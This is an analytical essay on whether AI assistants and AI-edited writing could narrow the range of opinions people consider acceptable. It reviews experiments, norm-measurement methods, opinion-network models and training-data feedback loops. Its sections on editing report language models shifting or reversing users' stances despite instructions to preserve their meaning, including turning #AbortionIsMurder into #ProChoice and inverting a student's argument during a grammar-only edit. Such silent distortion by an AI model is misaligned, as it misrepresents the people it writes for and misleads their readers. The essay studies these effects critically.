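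Research on flattery is closely related to this question but doesn't directly address it. Cheng and colleagues used situations in which a crowd of raters had judged that the user was in the wrong. People who got a flattering AI answer rated themselves as more in the right than people who got a critical one. Participants were asked for their own judgement, so their answers don't show whether they also expected other people to take their side.

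The only other evidence is a single question about scientific agreement in the covert persuasion pilot. None of this evidence shows whether an AI answer about a political issue changes which opinions people think they can voice. In Rwanda, perceived norms changed when personal beliefs hardly did, so the small effects on private opinion are a poor guide to any effects on perceived norms.

### Small effects that may not last

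An effect of 0.14 SD from a summary is below the usual threshold for a small effect, and it may not last a week. The Yale participants answered right after reading, Jakesch's answered in the same session as they wrote, and Song's whole experiment took about an hour. Dolan notes that the *Science Advances* study also measured only short-term effects. Its second experiment recorded opinions weeks before participants wrote the essay, which helps show that their opinions changed, but not that the change lasted. The closest follow-up data are from the covert persuasion pilot, whose effect on opinions had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

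Repeated use might make up for the fading. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell as saying that the effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, though nobody has tested this with summaries. The pilot's figures allow a rough calculation. A fall from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks means that about 84% of the effect remained from one week to the next. If somebody read one slanted summary a week on the same subject, and each added 0.14 SD, the total would level off at

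0.14 ÷ (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.9 SD

which is far larger than anything these experiments found. The calculation assumes that the tenth summary does as much as the first, and that is unlikely. Summaries seem to work best on subjects that are new to the reader, and a subject is new only once. In the covert persuasion experiment, people who got more arguments did not move further. Repeated summaries are more likely to keep a small effect from fading than to build a large one.

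Fading effects also matter less for voiced opinions than for private ones. A resident who accepts an assistant's sentence about local businesses in her letter to the council may return to her old view of the closure within a month, but the letter will still be on the council's website, and her neighbours will take it as her opinion.

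## How to measure a change in what the public thinks reasonable

To measure which opinions the public considers reasonable, researchers have to ask people about other people's opinions and find out what they will say publicly. Most studies of AI and opinion ask people what they themselves think, so they could not detect whether a letter written with an assistant's help has changed how the neighbours see the high street dispute. Slant ratings and coverage scores could not detect this either, because they describe only the assistants' answers.

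### Asking people about other people

Residents who guess how many of the 100 want the high street closed lose nothing by guessing wrong, so they may not think hard, or may exaggerate support for their own side. Paying for accuracy should reduce both problems. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) surveyed 3,152 Americans about trans women in women's sport and about whether people are too sensitive about race. Participants guessed the opinion of everyone in the study and, separately, of those willing to publish their views. A correct guess earned five extra tickets in a $100 lottery. People thought those willing to publish were further to the left than participants as a whole. The gap between the two guesses shows how unrepresentative people believe public debate to be, and AI answers might widen or narrow that gap.

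Researchers can check people's guesses about how many others hold a view against the survey's own results, but there is no such right answer to whether a view is acceptable to voice. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber dealt with this by paying participants whose rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the norm they expected others to recognise. In the town, a researcher could describe someone proposing each of the five positions at the public meeting and ask how reasonable most residents would find it. Each position needs its own question, because the range of reasonable positions can shrink at one end while the middle stays the same.

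Researchers should also ask people separately how common they think a behavior is and how many others they think approve of it, because an assistant could correct a mistake about one without correcting the other. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans vastly underestimated both how many fellow Americans behave in climate-friendly ways and how many support such norms.

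### What people will put their name to

Actions are harder to fake than ratings. The Pittsburgh experiment measured the stigma of an anti-immigration view by the gap between public and private donations. Morales and Samahita asked participants whether the researchers could post their opinion on Twitter, first anonymously and then with their name. Only 24% agreed to be named, although about 40% of those with strongly liberal views did. The researchers then offered people who had refused up to 50 extra lottery tickets to reconsider, which gave a rough measure of their reluctance.

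The measure also changes when participants learn what others chose. Some participants read that 60% or 67% of an earlier group had agreed to publish under their names, and others read that 13% or 7% had. Those who saw the high figures were more willing to publish.

Even an ordinary survey question can feel public to the person answering it. When participants knew that the researchers might publish their answers, their stated opinions moved 0.145 SD in the liberal direction, which is about as large as the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries. Two surveys that differ only in how private they feel could therefore appear to show a change in opinion as large as the one a researcher is looking for.

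The order of questions matters too. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about local opinion only after the donation, because asking first might have prompted people to think about their neighbours. But the donation may then have influenced their guesses about local opinion. A larger study could avoid both problems by asking a random half of the participants about norms and offering the other half the chance to act.

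### Hiding an answer in a count

Some people will not admit to a view even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment lets them report it indirectly. The researcher reads out a list of statements and asks participants only how many apply to them. For a random half of the participants, the list also includes the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to.

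*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives the counts from a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. The survey used two lists. The short one had four ordinary items, such as seeing campaign posters nearby, and the long one added having voted for someone because of a gift of money.

| Number of items that applied | People with the short list | People with the long list |
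|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 215 |
| 2 | 235 | 204 |
| 3 | 72 | 113 |
| 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 5 | not possible | 8 |
| Total | 622 | 569 |
| Average count | 1.73 | 1.96 |

Voters were assigned to the lists at random, so the four ordinary items should add the same amount to both averages. The extra 0.23 comes from the fifth item, which means that about 23% of voters had let money influence their vote. Far fewer said so when asked directly. A third group heard a fifth item that was only about receiving money, and for that item the list and the direct question gave similar figures, so Kenyans seem to have hidden that money influenced their vote but not that they received it.

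The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra item doesn't change how they answer the others. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes a way to check this. If both assumptions hold, then among people who openly admit to the sensitive item, the average count should be exactly one higher with the long list than with the short list.

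List experiments can track the gap between what people say and what they privately believe. The *Social Pressure Index* (2024), by the American think tank Populace, used them to estimate this gap among Americans in a survey with more than 19,000 responses. If the gap grew for a view that AI answers tend to leave out, that would suggest the view had become harder to voice.

But list experiments give very imprecise estimates. With nearly 1,200 people, the Kenyan figure could be anywhere from 13% to 34%. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 2,000 people, a list experiment can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 percentage points between two groups. The amount that people hide is typically below 10 points, so the method is far too imprecise for comparing the users of two assistants.

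### Separating the assistant from everything else

None of these instruments shows what caused a change. People who use chatbots are younger than people who don't, and opinions change for many other reasons.

Randomly assigning people different assistants solves most of this. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks. Akbulut and colleagues did it for five days and also studied attitudes to norms about seeking advice from humans and from AI. A political experiment could include norm questions in the same way, but it should probably assign assistants to whole towns rather than to individuals. If perceived norms change mainly when people know that others have heard the same thing, as in Oaxaca, an experiment that gives only one resident of a town an unusual assistant will miss most of the effect.

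Researchers who don't control an assistant can use the dates on which companies release products. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this gap for a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (change where people got the tool) − (change where they did not)

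If petitions grew by 50 words in Canada and by 10 in Australia, the estimated effect would be 40 words, assuming petitions in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Google's AI search summaries also reached different countries at different times. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares groups of Reddit forums over the same period. These studies measure writing and traffic, but a regular survey of perceived norms could use the same release dates.

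Outages let researchers measure what changes when people temporarily lose access to an assistant. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to estimate how submitting AI-written answers affects students' learning, and SMU, a university in Singapore, reports research showing that stock trading fell during outages. Students and traders react within minutes, but an afternoon is probably too short to change people's idea of what others will tolerate.

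A national ban lasts longer. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the ban rose, so many people classed as cut off may still have had access. A ban also draws heavy news coverage, which could affect opinion by itself.

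Researchers could also survey the same people before and after they start using an assistant, and compare them with people who have not started. It is too late to do this with the roughly half of American adults who have already started, but researchers could still study new features, or countries where fewer people use chatbots. People also choose when to start, and their reason for starting, such as a new job, might itself change their opinions.

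### ChatGPT and Reddit's largest political forum

The most ambitious study of whether AI assistants affect public debate shows how easily a comparison can mislead. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied the Reddit forum r/politics around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people, from the three months before and after the release and from the same months a year earlier. They used the earlier year as the comparison.

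They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on phrases that members of Congress from each party had used in 2021. "Death tax", for example, is a Republican name for the estate tax. They then classed each author as liberal, neutral or conservative by averaging the scores of the author's comments from June to the start of December 2021.

Compared with the previous year, liberal commenters moved 0.0030 to the left after the release and conservative commenters moved 0.0026 to the right. Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. People who rarely posted moved about four times as far as frequent posters. Comments that looked AI-written tended to agree with whatever they replied to, so the researchers attribute the shifts to ChatGPT's sycophancy. They also found that comments became less hostile.

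The published coefficients make it possible to separate the two years.

| Authors | Change in 2021–22, before ChatGPT | Change in 2022–23, around its release | Difference, reported as the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal, rarely post | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative, rarely post | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

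Nearly all of the effect comes from the year before ChatGPT's release, when both sides moved towards the middle. Hardly anything changed in the year of the release.

Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Suppose someone with no political lean posts three comments in autumn 2021 and happens to write "death tax" in one of them. The study classes this person as conservative, but their next three comments will probably be neutral. The comparison year's "before" months, September to November 2021, fall inside the period that determined the labels, so commenters look more partisan in those months than they were. Their later comments then seem to move towards the centre. The problem should be worst for people who rarely post, because their labels rest on few comments, and the measured effect is largest among them. The same problem doesn't arise in 2022–23, because the labels were a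 year old by then.

The timing also fits. The labelling period ends at the start of December, almost exactly a year before the release, so the artefact would appear as a sudden break on the release date. Wang and colleagues repeated their calculations with earlier release dates and found no polarisation. But with a date six months or a year earlier, regression to the mean would probably look like convergence, so those tests would not detect it.

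The evidence that occasional posters were using ChatGPT has the same weakness. Comments by liberal occasional posters grew by 3.1 words relative to the comparison year, but they got slightly shorter in the year ChatGPT was released. The fall in hostility is more convincing because it occurred in the release year. It might still reflect the end of the midterm campaign, since Americans had voted three weeks before the release and there was no such election a year earlier.

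The polarisation result could be real. The researchers could help settle this with a simple reanalysis that classes authors by their comments from early 2021, before either set of months begins. Even then, the study would show only what people posted. Reddit users say they often keep unpopular opinions to themselves, so a change in comments could reflect a change in who speaks.

### Why small effects are hard to find

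A simple experiment that compares two equal groups needs roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, one overt conversation | 120 |
| 0.14 SD, a default AI summary | 800 |
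| 0.034 SD, eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number needed, because the researcher can account for differences that already existed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the experiment needs only (1 − *r*²) times as many people.

This more than halved the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of Velez and colleagues' estimate, to 0.018 SD from the roughly 0.040 SD that a simple comparison of the same 2,566 people would have given. The sample size needed for a given precision varies with the square of that ratio, so they needed only about a fifth as many people. Even so, detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 2,800 people per group, more than twice their average group size. Their experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.05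 SD or more.

Questions about norms may benefit less, because people's guesses about their neighbours are probably less stable than their own opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, the number needed per group would fall only from 13,600 to 10,200. Comparing public with private behaviour requires even larger samples. With 1,600 people, the smallest change in the gap between public and private donations that the Pittsburgh experiment could reliably detect was about 13 percentage points. Detecting a change of 3 points would take about 28,000 people.

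### When the average stays the same

Even if a very large experiment found that AI answers had no effect on average opinion, the range of opinions people consider acceptable could still have narrowed. The election news in Pittsburgh similarly changed public donations but not private ones.

The town example shows how even a question about norms can fail to detect a narrower range of positions. Suppose a researcher asks residents, before and after an assistant becomes popular, which positions a person could voice at the meeting without seeming unreasonable.

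| Position | Say it is acceptable, before | Say it is acceptable, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban cars from the whole centre | 55% | 35% |
| 2. Close the high street all week | 85% | 85% |
| 3. Close it on Saturdays | 95% | 95% |
| 4. Leave it as it is | 95% | 95% |
| 5. More parking | 55% | 35% |

If a position counts as acceptable when at least half of residents say it is, the range of acceptable positions has shrunk from five to three, and 25 residents now hold a view outside it. The average private opinion can still be exactly 3, and the midpoint of the range is still 3. Researchers who asked only whether acceptable opinion had moved towards closure or towards parking would therefore miss the change. They would have to ask about each position separately to detect it.

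### One study that would test the claim

An AI company and independent researchers could recruit 30,000 regular users of an assistant, 100 in each of 300 towns, who agree that their version may differ from other people's. They would then randomly assign the towns to three groups.

| Towns | What the assistant does when someone asks about a public dispute |
|---|---|
| 100 | Answers as usual |
| 100 | Includes every position that at least 5% of the public holds, with the evidence for and against |
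| 100 | Includes only the two most common positions, at equal length |

Every version would be accurate, and the two altered ones would not argue for a side. The researchers could add a fourth group with slanted answers to test whether the range of opinions people consider reasonable moves as well as narrows, but this would require another 10,000 people. In half of the towns in each group, the researchers would tell participants that everyone taking part locally had the same assistant, to see whether shared knowledge matters as much as it did in Oaxaca.

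Participants would first complete a survey and use the ordinary assistant for four weeks. The versions would then differ for six months. Every assistant would offer a short weekly briefing on one of six disputes, some familiar and some new, because most people in the eight-week experiment had not come across the chosen subject after five weeks. Everyone would then return to the ordinary assistant and take a final survey three months later. The researchers would also survey 30 people in each town who were not taking part.

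The researchers would mainly measure how many positions a person considers acceptable to voice. They would also collect paid guesses about what others accept, private opinions, and decisions about whether to post a view on a local website. A random half of participants would post under their names and the rest anonymously. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so 100 people from one town provide less information than 100 people from across the country. If 1% of the variation in answers lies between towns, and earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.045 standard deviations between two groups.

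The claim would gain strong support if people with the two-position assistant came to accept fewer positions than people with the broad one, mainly because they rejected the positions their assistant left out. Named posts in favour of those positions should become rarer while anonymous ones stay about as common. Some of the difference in acceptance should remain after three months, and it should also appear among residents who never used the assistant.

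The results would count against the claim if the groups' ideas of what is acceptable differed by less than 0.05 SD, margin of error included, even in towns where participants knew they shared an assistant. Researchers would first have to confirm from conversation records that the groups had read different answers. A change in private opinion alone would be evidence of persuasion, not of a change in what people consider acceptable. If participants' ideas of what is acceptable changed but their neighbours' did not, the assistants would have influenced their users but not the wider town.

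## How small biases could grow through conversation and training data

A resident who never uses an AI assistant still reads letters and posts that her neighbours wrote with one. If those texts change what she thinks or says, she passes the influence on to other people who don't use an assistant. Her posts may later help train a new model, which then answers the next newcomer's questions about the high street.

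Two feedback loops could make a small bias grow. In one, people influence each other through posts that AI has edited, which could happen even if no company ever trained another model. In the other, AI influences what people write, and that writing becomes training data for later AI. Without at least one of these loops, repeated answers might keep a small effect from fading but could hardly make it grow.

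### Edits that change the writer's opinion

People who ask an assistant to polish a post usually want better wording and the same opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether language models preserve the opinion. They gave nine models from five families short texts people had written on 13 contested topics, and asked the models either to improve a Twitter post or to turn an argument into a post, while keeping "the user's voice and meaning". Software then scored the stance of every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

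The models shifted the opinions anyway, mostly in similar directions whichever company had built them. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. A request to make a post more engaging may invite a warmer tone towards whatever the post is about, which would explain why these shifts don't follow party lines. When somebody asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, another model turned the complaint into praise of her experience. Some of the posts about atheism were really about Christianity, so a warmer tone towards Christianity would count as a shift against atheism.

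The main results exclude edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would publish them. But these reversals show the direction of the bias most clearly.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | under 1% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gun control | 32% | under 1% | 21% | under 1% |
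| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 17% | 2% | 6% | under 1% |
| Death penalty | under 1% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, reversed far fewer texts than Gemma on most topics, but it still reversed about a fifth of the arguments against gun control. Some of the reversals recorded across the models may be scoring errors, since the scoring software agreed with human labels on about 87% of the original Twitter posts and no human raters scored the edited ones. Others are clear. For example, a Llama model was given a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder and returned it with #ProChoice.

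Asking for lighter edits doesn't solve the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after reading an expert's comments. They gave the same essays and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students had made small revisions that went in many directions, but the models made larger ones that all moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The meaning shifted even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America was not ready for these cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's corrected version kept the conclusion but gave the opposite reason, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

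Whoever writes the editing tool's instructions can change the direction of the shift. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added lines such as "You lean conservative", Gemma's shift in favour of abortion weakened, and stronger wording reversed it.

### How a network can enlarge a bias, or shrink it

To estimate what such edits might do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds:

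new opinion = λ × own initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions, as they appear

The weight λ is stubbornness. Someone with a λ of 1 never moves, and someone with a λ close to 0 goes along with the neighbours. AI comes in through the last three words, because people see each other's opinions only after the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, an opinion *x* appears as

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

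Here ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral, and *m* is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit.

Suppose the residents discuss the high street online, and their opinions are scored from 0 (firmly against any closure) to 1 (firmly in favour). Their average opinion is 0.4. The AI's neutral point is 0.8, and *m* is 0.9, so each post is 90% the writer's opinion and 10% the AI's. The average post then scores 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. The one-off bias is 0.04, which few readers would notice.

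With a λ of 0.3, the residents' average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. They now write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI edits again, and after the second round the average is 0.446. It goes on rising by smaller steps and settles near 0.476. The gain shrinks because people's initial opinions keep pulling them back and because the edits do less as the average approaches 0.8. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the total shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

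(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.89

The same formula gives very different results for other levels of stubbornness.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Factor | Where the average settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.589 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.436 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.416 |

With these edits, the network enlarges the bias only if people give their initial opinion less than about 47% of the weight. Above that, conversation dampens it. Conversation in the same town could easily enlarge the bias on a new proposal about the football ground but dampen it on abortion, where most people made up their minds long ago.

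The edits also make people look closer together than they are. Two residents at 0.2 and 0.8 are 0.6 apart, but their posts appear at 0.26 and 0.8, which is 0.54 apart, because the AI shifts only the post of the resident who disagrees with it. In the model, if everyone in the town reads everyone else equally, conversation brings these two residents to within 0.18 of each other whether or not AI edits their posts. With the edits, their posts look about 0.16 apart. Readers who judge the range of acceptable opinions by the posts they see would therefore think it narrower than the range people hold.

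Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users, and on smaller and larger networks from Facebook and Google Plus. They used Gemma's actual edits instead of the simple formula and assumed that a fixed share of users always posted through the AI. In the simulations about abortion, when that share was 60%, opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. The largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias.

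The 8.9 figure is a maximum and a ratio, so it can be high because the one-off bias was tiny. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning people keep only about a tenth or less of their initial opinion. I would treat 8.9 as a sign that large amplification is possible in principle, and 0.4 to 2 as a more sensible guess for disputes people care about.

### What the simulations leave out

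Some of the assumptions probably make the effect look too large. In the main simulations, users who adopt AI use it for every post and accept whatever it writes. Real people skip it, edit its suggestions or tire of it. LinkedIn introduced a button for improving posts but withdrew it in 2026, after more than two years. The simulations also assume that readers don't react to AI writing. Real readers might discount a post that sounds like a chatbot, in which case an edit meant to make the post more engaging would reduce its influence.

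Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in an extra set of simulations, in which people with stronger opinions used AI less often. Surprisingly, average opinion then moved further in the AI's direction. They also let people become less stubborn as their neighbours' posts moved away from their initial opinion, which reduced the shift. The AI never changed in any of these simulations, but a real company might correct a bias that researchers had pointed out, or introduce another with its next model.

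Everyone in the model posts in every round, however unpopular they think their opinion is. For studying which opinions people consider acceptable, this is the model's most important omission, because the same small bias could have a much larger effect if people could stay silent.

Suppose 55 of the town's 100 residents favour closing the high street and 45 don't. At first nobody knows which side is larger, and everyone posts half the time. Then an editing tool reverses the opinion in one in ten of the supporters' posts. If supporters conclude that they are outnumbered, they post only 28% of the time, the rate Zhao and colleagues found among Reddit users who thought they were in the minority.

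| Stage | Share of posts that favour closure |
|---|---|
| Before the editing tool | 55% |
| The tool reverses one in ten of the supporters' posts | 49.5% |
| Supporters think they are outnumbered and post less | 37% |
| The town stops using the tool | 41% |

In the last row, the AI is gone, but supporters still see a majority against them and still keep quiet. The temporary bias has had a lasting effect without changing anyone's opinion of the high street. With 60 supporters instead of 55, the same edits would have left 54% of posts in favour, and supporters would have had no reason to go quiet. A small bias may therefore have no effect in most disputes but a large effect in a few close ones, and an average over many topics would hide this. The example shows how the mechanism could work but not how often it does, because the speaking rates come from what Reddit users said they would do.

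*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models played 100 characters who rated the same film one after another. When each character could see the average of the earlier ratings, a slight early lead for one side tended to grow until that side dominated. When they couldn't see it, neither side gained a lasting advantage. Language models don't fear isolation as people do, so this is poor evidence about people. It is better evidence about AI agents that post or rate things online, which might join a majority that other agents started.

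### How later models could lose rare views

AI companies train their models on what people have expressed, so opinions that people keep to themselves are already scarce in the training data. AI could make them scarcer, because a model mostly reproduces the common views in its training text. When people publish what it writes, rare views make up a smaller share of the web text used to train the next model.

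In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) explain the loss with a die. If you roll it ten times and never get a 2, and then make a new die that matches those ten rolls, the new die can never land on 2. In the football ground dispute, 8 of the 100 residents want a referendum. If ten articles each report the view of one randomly chosen resident, there is a 43% chance that none mentions a referendum. With 100 articles, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. A view is therefore unlikely to disappear from an enormous training set by chance alone, although it may become rarer if models consistently underrepresent it.

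Web search is more vulnerable because a search tool may give the model only about ten passages. The effect is also faster, since an article can influence answers as soon as the tool finds it. Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They had a model answer a question from real web pages, expanded its answer into an article, added the article to the pages and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Even one AI-written article could start the process, because the models cited their own writing more often than other pages of similar quality.

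One of the questions was who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. The ten answers named different people at first, but after five rounds they all named the same ones. One streamer went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while another who had started in more than half disappeared. When the researchers repeated the simulation, the answers settled on different names. If political views behaved the same way, which ones people heard about would depend partly on luck.

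But nobody else published anything new in these simulations, whereas a real town has a newspaper, a council that publishes minutes and residents who write about local issues. Most of the questions were also about products, places and other things marketers care about, and a model may handle a political dispute differently.

People's own choices can speed up the narrowing. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models a community in which each person can either learn from the full range of knowledge or pay less for an AI version that leaves out the rare parts. When the AI version was 20% cheaper, the public's beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount, because people who chose it also stopped bringing rare ideas back to everyone else. Peterson calls this knowledge collapse. It doesn't happen in the model if enough people notice that rare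 knowledge is valuable and look for it.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have modelled how AI could gradually erode a society's shared knowledge by discouraging people from learning things for themselves, according to Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), accepts the risk but points out that the result depends on how much AI reduces people's effort to learn, which the three researchers did not measure. In politics, for example, a resident who asks an assistant about the football ground might skip the meeting where somebody would have brought up the sewers, and so never hear about the sewers or mention them to anyone else.

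### Is people's writing becoming more alike?

Later models would lose rare views only if AI first made what people publish more alike. Several experiments suggest that it does, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, reviews some of them. People who wrote argumentative essays with a chatbot-style model produced essays that were more alike. Writers who got story ideas from AI wrote better stories, but their stories were more similar to one another. In an analysis of 880,000 texts, Sourati and colleagues found that AI made style more uniform and less complex but did not change the core content.

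That last result matters here because a uniform style doesn't narrow the range of acceptable opinions. A hundred people can write to the council in the same polite style and still ask for five different things. The range would narrow only if AI changed which positions and reasons appear in the letters.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily took neither side 68.9% more often than people without AI. They said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs. The essays of people who used the assistant only lightly, mostly for information or advice, were as varied as those written without it.

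The comparison isn't a fair test of heavy use, because people chose how much to rely on the assistant. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The experiment with the 86 essays avoids this problem because the students and the models received the same essays, but the models moved them towards one side rather than towards neutrality. AI may well make opinions more alike without always making them more moderate.

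Some evidence points the other way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI handed in essays with much more AI-written text, but their essays were no more alike than those of students without access. The traces of AI disappeared when these students later wrote without it. AI's effect on writing may depend on whether people use it to replace their own ideas or to help express them, and an average across all users would combine both kinds of use.

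### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a loop between people and AI could entrench a belief, even a false one, because people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a resident tells an assistant that the closure ruined the shops. The company trains the next version on conversations like hers, and the new version tells her that the closure hurt trade. She takes this as independent confirmation and repeats her claim more confidently in her next conversation. The company then trains its model on that more confident claim, although nobody has looked at the shops' accounts.

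In their mathematical version, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations and from the AI's summary of what everybody believes. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means considering the other's stated belief as reliable as your own. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. An assistant with a billion users may not be far past it, because trust usually falls as groups grow. A company that trains on a million conversations gives each one very little weight, so the product of the number of users and the two trust levels may not grow at all. The model also assumes that neither the users nor the AI correct for the double counting.

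Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 characters, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, who started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, a central AI summarised the group's opinions and the characters updated theirs. On all four topics, the group converged close to one end of the scale. By contrast, chatbots in the *Financial Times* test drew simulated users away from the extremes. The results probably differ because the central AI had no source except the group, so nothing held it near the middle, whereas a commercial chatbot brings in views from its training text. The characters also received no new evidence.

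In one part of the study, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, especially ideas about morality, politics and religion.

| What they tested | Result for moral, political and religious ideas |
|---|---|
| Change over time, GPT-4 users | Less varied |
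| Change over time, GPT-3.5 users | More varied |
| Trend when a new version replaced an old one | Turned downward at all three dates |
| The most active 1% of users, after new versions | Lower on all four measures, but clearly more than chance on only two |

The first two rows conflict, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The third row doesn't fit the training loop very well, although it looks like stronger support. A new version arrives on a single day, and if users' messages change soon afterwards, users may be responding to its style or abilities, or different people may have started using it. Neither explanation requires the new version to have learned narrower views from earlier users. The messages are also mostly requests, and people who ask for fewer kinds of help haven't necessarily narrowed their opinions.

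### What works against the narrowing

New human writing is the simplest protection, because people keep publishing things that no model would have predicted and companies keep collecting them. Having several competing models could also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models on Wikipedia text and then retrained each group on its own combined output ten times. They kept the total amount of data the same, so each model in a larger group had less to learn from. The single model did best for the first few rounds but deteriorated quickly, and the group of four did best over all ten. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original Wikipedia text in each round also slowed the decline, though the number of models mattered more.

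Rival AI companies provide less of this protection than you might expect from how many there are. Hodel and West gave each model a different part of the data, while commercial assistants learn from much the same writing and often miss the same views. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, so a group of models might score well and still have lost an unpopular opinion.

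Companies can try to filter AI-written text out of their training data, but detectors make mistakes. In the student experiment, software flagged 6.6% of the text by students without AI access as AI-written, and some of those students may write in a similar style. A company that discarded all flagged text would lose some human writing too. Filtering also can't undo an assistant's influence on people. If a resident asks an assistant about the football ground and then writes a letter in her own words, the letter contains no AI-written text to filter out, but it may still leave out the sewers.

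The best direct evidence on whether models' answers are already becoming less varied is fairly reassuring. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models on 155 topics and split them into 70 million claims. They calculated an effective number of different claims, which counts common claims fully and rare ones only partly. By the same formula, the residents' five views on the football ground score about 4.3 because some are more common than others. An assistant that always split its answers evenly between homes and green space would score 2.

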